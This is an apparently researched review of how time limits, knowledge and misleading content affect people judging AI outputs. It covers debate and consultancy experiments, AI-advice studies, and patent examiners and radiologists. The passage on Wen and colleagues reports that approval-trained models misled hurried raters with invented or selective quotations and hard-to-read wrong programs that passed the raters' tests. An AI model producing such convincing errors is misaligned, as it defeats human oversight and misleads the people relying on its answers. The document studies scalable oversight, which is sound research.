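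Adding raters did little to correct hurried judgments. A vote among four participants, with more weight given to confident ones, scored only 1.4 points above the individual average, compared with a gain of about nine points when participants had the model. The individual score is consistent with knowing 31% of the answers and guessing the rest. If each of the four had known a different random 31%, at least one would have known the answer to 77% of the questions, and a confident minority could have carried the vote. Hurried readers may have missed the same things because they read the same opening pages and searched for the same words. They may also have been poor at telling when they were right, since their average confidence was 38%, about ten points below their accuracy.

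The group with the model was also overconfident. Its combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 88% of those 89.

A fifth participant in the reading task scored 89% without the model. Under the coverage model, that requires reading about 850 words a minute, more than three times the typical speed. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they concluded from their other contact with this person that the participant was a talented speed-reader. They excluded the result because someone who beats the model unaided can't stand in for a non-expert. They also excluded an MMLU participant who scored 84%. Excluding these participants makes it harder to find cases in which the model's help fails. Their scores also show that the same time limit can create a large gap for one person and none for another.

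The two tasks also allow a rough comparison between lack of time and lack of knowledge. When groups of four voted, access to the model closed 83% of the gap to unhurried readers on QuALITY, but only half of the gap to experts on MMLU. For individuals, the figures were closer, at 63% and 55%. The comparison is weak evidence because the people and questions differed and the expert score for MMLU is an estimate. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, since a hurried reader can check a quotation by searching for it, while someone who doesn't know the subject of an exam question has less to check the model's claim against.

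### Hiding the story and charging for each round

Judges who read quickly gain no advantage if the text is hidden from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the QuALITY story and let judges see only the quotations that debaters chose to reveal. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could each quote up to 250 characters per round, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

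The judges had no clock. After each round, a judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. Given enough rounds, the debaters could have revealed the whole story and removed the judge's disadvantage, so the researchers put a price on continuing. If p is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue,

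score = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80. Stopping adds log₂(0.80), or −0.32, to the score. Another round subtracts 0.05, so it improves the score only if the probability rises above 0.80 × 2^0.05, which is about 0.83.

However, the judge doesn't know which answer is correct, and the next round might lower their confidence in the one they favor. Suppose the round is equally likely to move that confidence from 0.80 to 0.90 or to 0.70. The expected gain is 0.047 points, slightly less than the deduction for the round. A judge who is 80% sure should therefore continue only if the next round is likely to shift that figure by more than about ten percentage points, up or down.

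Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project and the set of debaters changed.

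Some judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the mistaken debate verdicts (about six of only 24 or so), the judge had ended the debate after a single round. In another 8% (about two), the judge had switched sides and stopped at once, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. Many mistakes had several causes, and another round might not have corrected them all.

Overconfidence probably made stopping look better to judges than it was. A well-calibrated judge who is 95% sure expects to lose 0.29 points by stopping. But when judges in these debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. At that accuracy, a judge who stops with a stated probability of 0.95 loses an average of 0.58 points, twice as much as they expect. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round after the first one or after a judge changes their mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more.

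This penalty differs from a time limit in two ways. It applies to rounds, so a judge can think about one round for an hour without losing points. It also affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, since judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored. Many judges would have placed higher by giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately, which scores −1. Only the human debates averaged better than that, at −0.89. Human consultancies averaged −1.24, GPT-4 debates −1.20, and GPT-4 consultancies −1.16.

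*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also hid the story from judges, but its debaters were language models, and its judges were both people and weaker models. Debate helped these judges too. According to Wen and colleagues, the human judges were told to do their best without a time limit. The two studies that hid the story and set no time limit found a benefit from debate, while the two that showed the story and set a time limit found none. The studies also differ in the debaters' skill and the number of rounds, so the contrast does not show that time limits make debate fail.

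### Does training make errors harder to catch?

Wen and colleagues used time-limited raters to test whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes more convincing. Raters checked outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

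| Task and training signal | Rater errors before → after | False positive rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from Khan and colleagues' study | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it got wrong does not explain the increase. Raters also put in no less effort after training. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. On the programming task, they took an average of 558 seconds after training, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

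An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Lack of time can leave a rater guessing, but only misleading evidence or misplaced trust pushes accuracy below 50%. In diffusion-model terms, many of these items had a negative drift. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote.

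Raters had the same time limit before and after training, so the experiment isolates the effect of training. Wen and colleagues had no group without a time limit, so their results do not show how many of these errors an unhurried rater would have caught. The 93.5% from QuALITY can't be used as an estimate, because those readers never saw a model arguing for a wrong answer. A full reading should expose an invented quotation, but it may help less against an argument that states the facts correctly and misidentifies their causes.

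None of the training signals came directly from raters working under the three- or ten-minute limits. For the reading task, one reward model learned from judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected from people who had no time limit but could not see the full story, and the other learned from Arena votes. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate what raters in a pilot had tended to check. At least one of the models that fooled time-limited raters had therefore learned from judgments limited by missing text rather than by time.

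### Lack of time and lack of ability

A time limit is realistic because real overseers, including experts, are short of time. It also lets researchers widen or narrow the capability gap by changing one number, recruit ordinary readers instead of specialists, and reuse existing gold labels.

The main objection is that a time limit, like hiding a story from the judge, only withholds information, whereas a person who lacks skill can read every line of a program and still not know whether it works. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue on similar grounds in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judge and debaters should differ in several abilities, such as reasoning and factual knowledge, and not only in the information they can see.

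Researchers tested debate on nine tasks, using weaker language models in place of human judges, so they did not time anyone. When the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, debate made judges more accurate than answering without the article, but not more accurate than reading it. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge and debaters saw the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. If people behave similarly, success in an experiment that hides a story from the judge shows mainly that debaters can pass on evidence the judge is missing.

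Debate can also help when no information is hidden from the judge, but under narrower conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model criticize it and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. The critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, neither was true and the critic made no difference.

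A human judge needs time to check an objection to a program. A tight time limit might therefore do the most harm when the judge is also unskilled, because it would reduce the checking that made debate useful. This is a guess, since Elasky and colleagues used only models as judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on questions outside their expertise. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as mirror-image molecules or supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to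 73 on a 100-point scale.

The procedure sets no time limit for people judging alone and relies instead on an instruction not to consult the internet, books or chatbots. Only the group discussions had a set length, of 3 to 10 minutes, and the researchers excluded participants who finished too quickly. A debate contained at most 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. A participant who still did not know which debater had the facts right could reread it, but had no source to check it against. More time would probably have helped these judges much less than it would help someone who has to stop a quarter of the way through a story.

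## Experiments that vary the time or the stakes

Few researchers have varied how long people get to judge AI answers. The pilot by Parrish and colleagues varied the time only from 60 to 120 seconds, and there seem to be hardly any such experiments from 2025 or 2026. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, in which people make decisions with an AI's advice, judge news headlines or solve short reasoning problems.

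### Ten minutes or thirty

The closest recent experiment is about writing. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play city council members and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability. About half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot without a limit, people took 20 minutes on average. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to have access to a chatbot, which had all the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing the documents.

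With 10 minutes, participants who had the chatbot only at the beginning scored 3.80 on average, those who had it throughout scored 3.49, and those who never had it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, participants who started alone tended to do better. The extra 20 minutes helped them a lot but helped those who had the chatbot from the start only modestly (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). Those who had the chatbot from the start also didn't remember more of the documents when they had longer.

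If rating works the same way, a rater who reads the model's argument first may gain less from a longer time limit than one who starts with the source text. But an essay differs from a verdict, and nobody has tested this on raters.

### Time pressure and AI advice

A person in a hurry can save time by accepting an AI's advice. With more time, people may reject more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Suppose 70% of the advice on a set of yes-or-no questions is right, and extra time raises the rejection rate by 14 percentage points for wrong advice and 6 points for right advice. The gain (0.3 × 14) and the loss (0.7 × 6) are both 4.2 points, so overall accuracy stays the same even though people catch more errors.

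Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, directly measured how time affects people's response to wrong AI advice. They had 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predict whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice items with feedback, each worker made 36 predictions while seeing an AI's prediction. Each item lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, in blocks that came in random order, and workers could not move on early. On eight items the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so workers who rejected it were right.

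Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. The fitted slope is about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The interval is wide because workers made only 94 such judgments at each time limit. The slope can't continue for long, since another minute would add 60 points and take the rate past 100%. It probably reflects workers going from barely taking in ten facts to having read them all.

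A second experiment, with 479 workers, tested whether a fixed amount of time would improve accuracy more if workers spent more of it where the AI was least reliable. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Other groups had the same average time, divided evenly or at random. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in every group with AI advice, and 61.9% among people who worked alone with 25 seconds per item.

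The averages do not show how much the AI's advice affected accuracy on low-confidence items that the AI got wrong. People working alone with 25 seconds got 61.8% of these items right. People who saw the wrong prediction got 37.5% right with 25 seconds and 36.4% with about 18 seconds. The wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 24 points, and seven more seconds raised it by only about one. Accuracy was higher, at 43.8%, in a group that had 25 seconds and was told that the AI's confidence was low.

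Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used puzzles in which everything a person needs is on the screen. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of if-then rules to their symptoms. The best medicine earned full credit and a second-best one earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no clock or with one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. Nothing happened when the countdown reached zero, but people still hurried:

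| AI advice | Time per puzzle, no clock → clock | Average score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s → 44 s | 66% → 51% | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 76 s → 41 s | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79 s → 55 s | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Without AI advice, time pressure lowered scores by 15 points, though given the standard errors, the true loss could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, time pressure lowered scores by only 3 points, but people followed bad advice 18 percentage points more often (p = 0.008). That increase is compatible with the small drop in scores because only 40% of the advice was bad, and half of that still earned half credit, so the increase would lower the average score by about 5 points at most. A developer who looked only at the average score would therefore miss most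 of the increase in reliance on bad advice.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without the clock. The increase in following bad advice was smaller (from 51% to 56%) and not statistically significant. People who had worked with the clock kept up their speed after it disappeared. Experiments that switch the same person between limits, such as the one by Rastogi and colleagues, may therefore understate the effect of a limit. Raters who learn a task under a tight limit may also stay fast when the limit is relaxed.

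Whether time pressure makes people rely more on an AI seems to depend on when they see its advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. People under time pressure may keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they see its advice first and their own if they answered first.

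Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a less consistent pattern. They had 302 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Each correct decision earned $0.50, but for a third of the reviews, only if participants finished within 30 seconds. With this limit, they took about 20 seconds instead of 30, and their accuracy fell by roughly 3% in relative terms (97% interval 1% to 6%). When ChatGPT explained the AI's verdicts, participants under time pressure were less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the advice was right, but also less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong. The second result doesn't fit the idea that pressure makes people stick to their first answers.

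Haduong and Smith also raised the stakes by deducting $0.80 for each error. Participants spent 40% longer on their first decision, but their accuracy barely changed. People working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, so the extra time helped little. Several participants said they guessed because they saw nothing in the text that would settle the question.

### Quick and considered judgments of headlines

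News headlines are closer to AI answers in one respect, because a reader has to decide whether a fluent claim is true. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked 1,012 people whether headlines that had appeared on social media, half of them false, accurately described something that had happened. About 600 of them judged each headline twice. They had seven seconds for the first answer, which was the average reading time in a pre-test, and had to memorize a pattern of dots at the same time. They then saw the headline again with no time limit and nothing to memorize. The others answered once and took as long as they liked.

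In the fitted model, reconsidering cut the odds that people would accept a false headline by about a third (95% interval 22% to 41%) and left the odds for true headlines almost unchanged. If people accepted 30% of false headlines at first, they would accept about 23% on reflection. The effect was about the same whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics. In a separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, reflection again improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

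People asked to answer twice may guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, the same three researchers raise this concern about earlier experiments on deliberation. The comparison with people who gave only one, unhurried answer partly addresses the concern, because they too were better at telling true from false than people giving hurried first answers. On neutral headlines, they also did better than people who had answered quickly and then reconsidered. A quick first answer seems to affect the second, so asking raters for a fast answer and then a review may not be as good as asking for one unhurried answer.

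Bago and colleagues changed time and mental load together, so their results cannot show how much of the benefit came from time alone. The participants also had no source to consult and could correct themselves only because they already knew enough about the world to find some headlines implausible.

### A month's income for a right answer

Some of these errors might come from people not trying very hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Students could win a bonus for a correct answer, and the researchers randomly assigned its size by session. The standard bonus was about $1.30, and the very large one was about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. No time limit was tight enough to matter.

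Some problems have a tempting wrong answer that is easy to check. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10, which would make the bat 110 and the total 120.

Other problems need a particular way of thinking. In the card problem, a friend says that every card in a deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the task is to turn over only those that could prove the friend wrong. These are the 8 and the brown card, but people often choose the green one, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. In a probability problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is

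(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

Most people's answers are far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is. The fourth type of task tested whether people's estimates would shift toward an irrelevant number.

With the large bonus, students spent an average of 72 seconds (39%) longer on each question. On bat-and-ball questions, correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. No other task showed a statistically significant improvement. Sixty-eight forecasters, most of them researchers, had expected performance to improve by about 25% on average.

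The estimates from these experiments can be set beside each other, as long as one remembers that Enke and colleagues varied the stakes and the students chose how much longer to spend:

| Task | Extra time | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting reversed AI predictions (Rastogi and colleagues) | 15 s | +15 (2 to 27) |
| Puzzles without AI advice (Swaroop and colleagues) | 42 s | +15 (2 to 28) |
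| Puzzles with AI advice shown first (Swaroop and colleagues) | 35 s | +3 (−1 to 7) |
| Bat-and-ball questions (Enke and colleagues) | 56 s | +10 (2 to 18) |
| Card problem, abstract version (Enke and colleagues) | 52 s | −5 (−13 to 3) |
| Probability problem, abstract version (Enke and colleagues) | 142 s | −3 (−9 to 4) |

How much an extra minute of judging time helps depends on the task. The largest gains come from tasks where people know what to do but need time to do it. A student who doesn't see that the brown card matters can reread the problem for an extra minute and choose the green card again. Rewording the problem helped far more than money. With the standard bonus, 19% of students solved the version with numbers and colors, while 59% solved the same logical problem when it was about catching under-age drinkers in a bar.

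Extra effort also fails to help when people spend it on the wrong thing. In *Raising the Stakes*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted decisions, people with more at stake deliberated longer but deferred to wrong AI advice more often, though the increase in deference was only a trend. Students in Nairobi were almost equally confident at both bonus levels, so a rater's confidence may not show whether the extra effort helped.

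### Half an hour without the needed knowledge

The extra time in these experiments was mostly under three minutes, and a much longer limit might let people acquire the knowledge they lack. GPQA, a 2023 benchmark by Rein and colleagues, gives an idea of how much that helps. Experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. People who held or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognized their own mistakes.

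Guessing would give 25%, so half an hour of searching gained the non-experts at most nine points. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to about 12% of the questions, compared with 53% for the experts. Their accuracy appears to have nearly levelled off at a low level, but nobody varied their time, so a full day of study might have helped more.

These figures are evidence about people rather than current AI models, which have improved greatly on GPQA since its release. Experts wrote the questions to be hard for non-experts even with a search engine, so the gap between the two groups would be smaller on ordinary questions in the same subjects. The gap is even larger on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, because it keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

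### Time, knowledge or misleading content

A developer can find out what is holding raters back by changing one thing at a time. If accuracy rises when raters get more time with the same material, they were short of time. If accuracy stays low until someone with training takes over, the original raters lacked knowledge or the right approach to the problem. If raters do worse with the AI's output than they would alone in the same time, the output is misleading them.

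| Main limit | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Questions about a long story | 48.6% right in five minutes, 93.5% for unhurried readers |
| Time | Rule-based puzzles without AI advice | 51% in 44 seconds, 66% in 86 seconds |
| Knowledge or insight | Abstract card problem | No gain from 52 more seconds |
| Knowledge or insight | GPQA | 34% for non-experts after half an hour, 65% for experts |
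| Misleading content | Pass-or-fail predictions with wrong AI advice | 61.8% right alone, 37.5% with the advice, both in 25 seconds |

More time sometimes helps people resist misleading content, provided they have something to check it against. Readers of false headlines could use their knowledge of the world, and the workers who rejected reversed predictions had practiced on similar students. Without such a check, people can slow down and still be misled. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants took much longer when the AI's explanations were extremely persuasive. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study used their full three minutes and still did worse than chance when evaluating a model trained on human approval.

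All of these limits can affect how a rater evaluates a single AI output. A rater with ten minutes to check a long summary of a drug trial might never reach the page with the wrong dose, might read a flawed statistical test without recognizing the flaw, and might believe a false claim because a selective quotation seems to support it. More time would let the rater reach the dose, but catching the flawed test requires knowledge of statistics, and catching the selective quotation requires the original paper and time to read it.

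## What happens when patent examiners and radiologists get less time

In online experiments on time limits, people who are new to a task usually spend seconds or minutes on each item. Patent examiners and radiologists check complex material for a living, and their mistakes affect inventors and patients. A US patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion reduces the hours allowed per application, so researchers can see what the same person does with less time.

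### Fewer hours per patent application

A patent examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (known as prior art) and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners using data on 1.4 million applications from 2001 to 2012. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets an examiner's hours by field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, the hours fall by about half:

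| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7, in points | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
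| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Both grant-rate columns compare each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the increase does not come from generous examiners being more likely to reach GS-14. The last column also separates the effect of promotion from that of experience, which is possible because examiners stay in a grade for different lengths of time. The office granted 68% of all applications in the data, so an increase of 10 to 19 percentage points is large.

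Grant rates jumped at each promotion above GS-12 and eventually fell while examiners stayed in the same grade. At GS-14, they fell to more than five percentage points below where they had started in that grade. If experience alone made examiners lenient, the rates should have kept rising. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, because examiners also get raises within a grade that leave their hours unchanged. Promoted examiners don't seem to get better applications, since supervisors assign them more or less at random within a field and the mix of applicants barely changed with promotion.

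Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation for the higher grant rates. The last two promotions let examiners sign off on some or all of their own decisions. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't give examiners that authority, but supervisors may informally check less of a senior examiner's work.

Frakes and Wasserman's main reply is that rejections for obviousness became rarer while other kinds did not decline. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier document that covers it, but to reject it as obvious, she usually has to piece together several documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and this share fell by about five points between GS-7 and GS-14. This fits a shortage of time, although an examiner who was avoiding work might also drop the most laborious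 rejections first.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. They supplied an average of 55% of the prior art listed on granted patents, with applicants supplying the rest, and their share fell by two to five percentage points over the same promotions. The measure is crude because it counts documents rather than hours of searching, and it leaves out rejected applications.

### Were the extra patents invalid?

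To test whether a higher grant rate meant that examiners were making fewer mistaken rejections, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards and spend more on each application. Of these inventions, 44% were accepted by both foreign offices. The rate was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners (95% interval about 3 to 11).

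A small drop in the share of patented inventions accepted abroad can mean that the extra patents are very weak. Suppose an examiner with plenty of time grants 60 of 100 applications, and the foreign offices both accept half of those inventions, or 30. With less time she grants 70, and the foreign offices both accept 43%, which is still 30. If she would have granted the original 60 either way, none of the ten extra inventions passed abroad. With a drop of three points instead of seven, about three of the ten would have passed. These starting rates are invented, and a foreign rejection doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, but the extra patents were clearly weaker than the rest.

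In 2010 the patent office gave every examiner, promoted or not, two more hours per application. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), by the same two researchers, studied how this change affected drug patents. Signs of validity improved for secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. Promotions had the opposite effect. After a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also accepted fell by about ten percentage points.

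Patents on active ingredients showed no such drop. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, so they may have had enough time for these applications even after a promotion. The effect on secondary patents was stronger when examiners could not have seen the European office's search report, which suggests that another office's search can make up for some of the missing time.

*Why weak patents?* (2017) argues that ignorance can't fully explain why examiners grant weak patents. Examiners tend to search harder on the weaker patents that they go on to grant, which implies that they can recognize many of them. However, an examiner who suspects that an invention is obvious still has to find the right documents and write the argument, and she can run out of time before she finishes.

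Examiners still report being short of time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) held six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners for *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025). In most groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search. The patent office had raised the time examiners get by an average of 9% in 2019, and decisions that broke the rules fell by 27% between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. But the office never rigorously tested whether the extra time was the reason, and its officials told GAO that more time brings diminishing returns. The office raised its production goals in October 2025. Robertson (2025) reports in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expect quality to slip as a result.

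### Radiologists at double speed

The patent studies rely on changes that the researchers did not control, but in 2015 Sokolovskaya and colleagues at a New Jersey hospital ran a small experiment, which Keen (2015) describes in *The tradeoff dilemma*. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, about ten minutes per scan, and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time. The researchers assigned the scans at random, and another experienced radiologist checked the reports for mistakes.

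The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five radiologists did worse at double speed. Five of the 16 misses at double speed were on the simplest scans, so the extra errors were not confined to subtle cases.

With so few reports, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, even if every report is treated as independent. They were not fully independent, because two of the radiologists made more mistakes than the others at both speeds. The radiologists also had to change their usual pace abruptly, which may be harder than working at a fast pace they have practiced. In an interview (*Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, 2015), Sokolovskaya called for a study at several hospitals with more scans and a more typical mix of cases.

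Later studies are larger but observational. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 643 errors in brain and spine imaging from 2014 to 2020. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts with at most 19 scans and 3.03 per 1,000 on shifts with 67 to 90. The paper reports this difference as a 226% increase, but its figures give 126%. A nine-hour shift allows about 28 minutes per scan when there are 19 scans and about eight minutes when there are 67.

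These rates count only the errors that the hospital detected. If its radiologists err about as often as those in other studies, the hospital usually detected only a small fraction of their errors. The analysis also did not adjust for shift length or scan difficulty. Longer shifts allow more scans and cause more fatigue, which could exaggerate the effect of less time per scan. Busy shifts may also include more simple scans, which would hide part of the effect.

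Reading times at the same hospital probably reflect the difficulty of the scans as well as time pressure. *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors at a Large Tertiary-Care Academic Medical Center* (Ivanovic et al., 2023) compared 564 scans with errors to 1,019 without, matched by radiologist and type of scan. Errors were more common on busy shifts, but the scans with errors had also taken longer to read, averaging 16.3 minutes rather than 14.8. A busy shift reduces the time available for every scan, so it is a better (though imperfect) measure of time pressure than the minutes a radiologist chose to spend on one.

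### When finding nothing means approval

In the simplest diffusion model, less time makes both kinds of error more likely. For patent examiners and radiologists, the errors may lean toward one kind, because both look for a problem and give a default verdict if they don't find one. An examiner who stops searching before she finds a decisive document grants the patent, and a radiologist who stops before finding an abnormality reports that there is none.

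A rater of AI output can have a default too, and it determines which errors a time limit causes. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are correct, and a rater has time to finish checking only half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. She makes no mistakes on those she finishes. Her results then depend on what she does with the others:

| Verdict on unfinished outputs | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
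|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Reject | 60% | 0% | 50% |

Accepting gives the highest accuracy because most outputs are correct, but it lets through half of the wrong ones. Rejecting stops all the wrong outputs but also discards half of the correct ones.

Evidence from both professions fits this pattern. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, applicants are no more likely to appeal against rejections by hurried patent examiners, which suggests that time pressure doesn't make examiners more error-prone in both directions. In an earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues, 14 radiologists read 90 images in three batches at different speeds and raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Together with the extra misses in Sokolovskaya's experiment, this suggests that hurried radiologists become more likely to report nothing.

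*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compares 190 errors in which radiologists overlooked something with 64 in which they saw it but misjudged it. Radiologists were reading 6.0 scans an hour when they overlooked something, compared with 5.0 when they misjudged it. Relative to oversights, misjudgments were about twice as likely among radiologists with five or fewer years of experience. Haste seems to make radiologists search less thoroughly, and inexperience seems to affect how they interpret what they find.

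The default decision can also take less work than the alternative. A patent examiner has to justify a rejection in writing but can grant a patent with almost no explanation. Raters face the same incentive if they can accept an AI model's program with one click but must describe a bug to reject it. Asking raters to "mark any errors" in a summary also makes approval the default, because a rater who marks nothing has approved the whole text. A developer can reverse this default by telling raters to accept only claims they have confirmed, but they will then reject more correct claims.

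A choice between two answers has no default unless raters can choose a tie. Without a default, a hurried rater may favor the longer or more confident answer, so the direction of the errors depends on which answers have those features. If a model has already recommended one answer, its recommendation can act as a default. This may partly explain why Wen and colleagues' hurried raters accepted so many wrong answers.

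### How raters differ from these professionals

Patent examiners are engineers and scientists, and radiologists are specialist doctors, so they usually know what a decisive document or an abnormal scan looks like. Many raters lack such training, so they might catch fewer additional errors when given the same extra time.

The professionals also have reasons to use all the time they get. Supervisors review samples of examiners' work, although GAO found that supervisors can omit some errors from an examiner's evaluation. Matcham concludes in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* that patent screening works fairly well, largely because examiners are well motivated. Some examiners told GAO that they work unpaid hours to finish. By contrast, most judges in the 90-second debate experiment stopped early, and giving more time to people who stop early may not change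 much.

Unlike CT scans, patent applications are written to win approval. Examiners told GAO that some applicants rewrite their claims after the first decision, knowing that examiners get much less time for the second. One examiner gets four hours to review what may be an entirely new set of claims. Other applicants submit so many earlier patents that an examiner can't read them all.

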